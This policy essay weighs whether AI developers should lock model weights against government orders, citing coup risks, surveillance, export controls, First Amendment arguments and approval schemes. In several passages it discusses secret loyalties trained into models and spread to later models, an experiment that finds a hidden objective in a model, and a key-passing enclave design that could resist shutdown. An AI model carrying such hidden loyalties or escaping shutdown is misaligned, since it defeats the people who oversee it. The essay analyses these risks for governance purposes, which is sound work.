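*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most serious reason to limit a government's control of advanced AI. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to carry out orders. AI that could replace them would remove that check. In one scenario, a head of state cites national security to move all frontier AI development into a new agency, and gains sole access to its best systems. He uses them to win elections, watch the population and prosecute opponents selectively, and eventually dissolves the legislature.

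As soldiers and officials lose the power to refuse, the people who supply the AI matter more. A developer that kept control of its weights could decline to train away a model's refusals, and the government couldn't remove them on its own.

But Davidson and colleagues also warn that a chief executive could secretly train a model to serve him and have it build the same loyalty into later models, including some that the military might use. They want security measures that work even against senior executives, and more government oversight of AI companies. They argue for preventing any small group from controlling the most capable models. A safeguard that blocked the president but let the chief executive retrain the model would leave half of the problem in place.

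One company's refusal may also achieve little. On the day Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work, according to a news report quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, so that one company's hidden loyalties can't spread through the whole military. That policy would also make it easier to replace a supplier that refuses.

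The best argument for a technical lock is that legal rights protect a developer least when the government has stopped obeying courts. Such a government could still occupy the data centers and threaten the staff until they ran the model for it, but the lock might prevent it from retraining the model or moving it elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but they expect some leaders to try to seize power only if they see an easy opportunity. Even an imperfect lock could help deter those leaders.

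### Secret and unlawful demands

A developer may also want to refuse because it thinks an order is illegal, or because the law permits something it considers wrong. Amodei gave an example of the second case in February. He pointed out that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not rule out this use.

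Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thinks Anthropic was wrong to insist on its limits. He concedes that the NSA has interpreted surveillance law aggressively, and says one might have hoped that phone companies would take a similar stand.

If a company objects to a lawful use, it can say so publicly and decline the contract. If it thinks an order is unlawful, a judge is better placed to decide than either the company or the agency. The judge needs time to act, so courts should normally suspend an order to disclose weights until any appeal is over. A delay before the KMS accepts a new image would also give the judge time, without making compliance impossible.

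Secrecy makes this harder. A secret order can still go before a judge, but outsiders can't tell whether the government is making many such demands or stretching its powers. The public also can't check officials' requests for early access to models against the framework that Conner discusses, because it is unpublished.

Winning in court may not be enough either. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who made the case against Anthropic, is now also on Trump's task force on superintelligence. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that he promised to use export controls and other executive powers against uncooperative companies. A developer could defeat an order for its weights and then lose permission to sell its model. The right to contest an order therefore gives a developer little protection unless courts also stop the government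 from retaliating through other laws.

### The trust of foreign customers

A bank in Frankfurt might prefer a developer that can resist the US government. The export controls of June 2026 gave the bank reason to worry. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites legal commentators who called these the first export controls to restrict access to a running model, rather than shipments of chips or transfers of weights. It concludes that the US government can withdraw a hosted model at any time without notice, and that customers usually have no contractual remedy.

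Locking the weights wouldn't solve the bank's problem, because the government didn't need the weights to cut off access. To keep its prompts private, the bank needs confidential computing with attestations that its own software checks. To protect itself against losing the service, it needs a second supplier or a model it can run itself. A lock would mainly assure the bank that no government had secretly altered the model, and only if the developer couldn't be forced to approve a change.

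### Are weights speech?

If weights counted as speech, the First Amendment would limit what the US government could do with them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether they do, but argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections anyway.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. A reader can't learn anyone's opinions from the table W in the first section, with rows (2, −1) and (0, 3). Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law can restrict the transfer of weights because of the dangerous things they make possible, and that courts have repeatedly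 upheld such restrictions even on source code.

Another article in Lawfare takes the opposite view, that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be "pure speech". If a court agreed, it would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason for a restriction and to tailor it narrowly.

Most of the debate over whether weights are speech is about whether the government can stop a company from publishing or distributing them. An order to hand them over doesn't stop the company from saying anything. Courts regularly order people to produce letters and emails, which are plainly speech, so even a ruling that weights are speech might give a developer little protection against having to hand them over.

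A developer would have a much stronger First Amendment case against an order to alter its model, for example to make it praise the president, than against an order to copy a file. Developers write documents that set out the values a model should have, and *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that regulating their contents runs into the First Amendment. In 2024, the Supreme Court recognized in *Moody v. NetChoice* that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but Rozenshtein notes that several justices doubted how far that principle goes.

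Vagle's approach has the practical advantage that nobody has to decide first whether weights are speech. When US law requires a license for speech, it usually also requires clear standards, a quick decision and access to a court, and the government has to justify a refusal. Congress could attach similar protections to orders for weights.

### Who should decide?

The main objection to letting companies refuse their government is that nobody elected them. Thompson argues that Amodei, unlike Congress and the president, does not answer to voters. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, asked, "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" According to Lawfare, Michael called Anthropic's position "undemocratic" and said no company should impose policies beyond those Congress had passed.

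The objection is persuasive when a company wants to override a rule made by a legislature. It is weaker here because Congress had passed no detailed rules on the military uses in dispute. Hegseth had set the policy himself in a January memo, which told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into all its AI contracts within 180 days. A company that declines those terms is turning down a customer, which businesses normally may do. Voters' power to remove a president who chooses a bad supplier doesn't oblige every supplier to sell.

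Thompson's own argument is about power. He reasons that if AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, as Amodei has suggested, no state will tolerate a private company that claims independence from it. The company would have to accept a subordinate position, or the government would destroy it or remove its leader. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* similarly describes the dispute as a struggle between corporation and nation-state. Thompson's argument is a prediction rather than a justification, since being able to destroy a company doesn't make it right to do so. But a developer should take it seriously, because a lock meant to keep the government out could prompt the government to take over the company or forbid it to train another model.

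The public also has good reason to fear a company that nobody can compel. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a developer could acquire advanced cyberweapons and intelligence analysis through models it uses internally, without the democratic checks that apply to a state. Even if the weights were locked against everyone else, the developer could still use the model for itself. Independent custodians could reduce this danger, but only if they could also restrain the developer. If they rejected every government request but approved anything the developer wanted, they would make the developer more powerful.

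### Security and emergencies

Governments also have a legitimate interest in keeping frontier models from foreign spies. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat securing frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) says that advanced AI has gone from commercial software to something people view as a strategic national asset.

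This interest justifies security standards, inspections and help with vetting staff, but it doesn't by itself justify taking a copy of the weights, because each additional copy is another target for thieves.

An emergency could justify greater government control over a developer. Suppose foreign hackers are attacking hospitals, and a developer has an unreleased model that is unusually good at finding the security flaws the hackers exploit. The government needs the model's answers within hours, and the fastest way to get them is to order the developer to run the model and give the hospitals priority.

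The weights themselves would matter if the developer could no longer operate the model, perhaps because it had gone bankrupt, or if its executives were the threat. In those cases an unbreakable lock would be harmful, but a lock that several outside bodies could open together would not be, as long as they could act quickly.

Some agencies may want permanent control rather than emergency access. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that a government "cannot verify what it cannot inspect", and that it needs models that it can adapt to classified data on isolated networks and that no supplier can withdraw. It proposes using open-weight models, which anyone can download. That weakens the case for compulsion, because an agency that can do its job with an open model, or buy a copy from a willing developer, doesn't need to seize one. The agency gains from compulsion only when closed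 models are much better than open ones.

### Does the privacy case for encryption apply?

The main argument for encrypted messaging is that it protects people who are not under suspicion. A weakness that lets police read one suspect's messages may let them, or a hacker, read everyone's. Users also have a personal interest in private conversation, which many legal systems recognize as a right. Encryption also rarely blocks every route to the evidence, since police with a warrant can still search the suspect's phone.

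A model's weights belong to one company and are not messages between two people. The company has a commercial interest in keeping them secret, which is different from an individual's right to privacy. A model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data, so its weights may contain some personal information. Removing that information before training would protect people better than encrypting the weights.

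The number of people affected still matters, because a government with a powerful model can invade the privacy of millions by searching their messages. But it could do that with another company's model, or by sending the messages to a model it doesn't possess. Limits on what governments may collect and search would protect those people whichever model officials used.

The usual privacy arguments for encryption apply almost unchanged to prompts, because people tell AI services about their health, marriages and legal troubles, much as they would tell a friend. A developer can therefore defend strong encryption for its users without claiming that its own weights deserve the same protection.

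### Would a lock also prevent correction?

Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. A team that could only send prompts failed, while teams with access to the training data succeeded. An outside inspector looking for secret loyalties would therefore need much more than an ordinary customer's access. A lock would prevent a thorough inspection unless its designers had built in tools for examining the model inside the TEE.

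Incident response has the same problem. Suppose a model in service begins helping users break into power companies. Its developer can stop the service, but investigators will want to know why the model's behavior changed, and engineers will want to retrain it. Neither is possible if nobody can reach the weights. But if the developer can approve a program that retrains the model, a government can order the developer to approve one that removes its safeguards. Outside custodians could approve the first program and reject the second, but they would need enough expertise to tell them apart.

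Most locks wouldn't prevent a shutdown. Whoever runs the machines can cut the power, and the KMS can stop releasing the data key. The exception is a design in which running TEEs pass the key to one another so that the developer needs no recovery copy. If those machines were spread over several countries, officials would have to switch off all of them, because any machine still running could pass the key to new ones. Anyone building such a system should include a way to stop it without revealing the weights.

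### Access with conditions

The simplest compromise is to require a court order. The judge could ask why the government needs a copy of the weights rather than just the ability to run the model, and could limit who may hold the copy and for how long. This works best if the developer can appear and argue its case. In a secret hearing with only the government present, the judge would have to rely on the agency's account of the danger and the technology.

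Another option is to require approval from several bodies. Suppose a court, a congressional committee and an independent regulator each approve 30% of abusive requests and 90% of justified ones, and decide independently. The same calculation as for key custodians gives these results:

| Approvals needed | Abusive requests that succeed | Justified requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 30% | 90% |
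| 2 of 3 | 22% | 97% |
| 3 of 3 | 2.7% | 73% |

Requiring approval from two of three bodies stops more abuse and rejects fewer justified requests than relying on one body. Requiring approval from all three stops far more abuse but rejects about a quarter of justified requests. The benefits shrink if one party controls all three bodies, or if all three depend on the same classified briefing.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes prohibiting the executive branch from using most AI in certain sensitive areas, such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence, without specific approval from Congress. The president would submit a detailed plan covering the system, its safeguards, its users and the changes they could make. Congress could amend the plan and would then vote on it as an ordinary bill. Testing and some narrow AI systems would not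 need approval.

Under this proposal, suppliers that willfully helped with an illegal deployment could face civil and criminal penalties. A developer would then have a legal duty to refuse, a much stronger position than a private objection. O'Keefe acknowledges that Congress is gridlocked and short of technical expertise, and proposes a new research office with separate staff for each party. The process suits deployments that agencies can plan months ahead, but it is too slow for responding to an attack on hospitals, so Congress would need a separate emergency procedure that expired quickly. Congress would also have to add rules for orders to hand over weights, because the proposal only covers how the government uses AI.

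Inspection without copying would meet many of the government's security needs. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. Davidson and colleagues suggest hashing a model's weights right after training and storing the hash in several safe places. An auditor could later compare 32-byte hashes instead of taking terabytes of weights, and a mismatch would show that someone had changed the model. A match wouldn't reveal a loyalty trained into the original model, so auditors would also need to examine the training data and code.

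Public reporting would help outsiders notice overreach. Messaging companies can publish the number of requests they receive, but a count is of little use for weights, because a single order could transfer an entire model. A useful report would show whether the government had demanded that the developer disclose, run or alter the model, and whether a court had approved. The government could delay publication during an emergency, with a deadline that only a judge could extend.

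All of these conditions would be more secure if Congress wrote them into law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, objects that the Pentagon and companies are settling such questions through case-by-case haggling. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, also calls for Congress to get involved. Michael's appeal to what Congress has passed also supports settling these questions through legislation.

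If Congress authorized what a developer fears, such as wider surveillance or easy access to weights, the developer could no longer object that officials were acting without a mandate. It could still challenge the law in court, campaign to change it, or decide not to train a model it wouldn't want the government to have.
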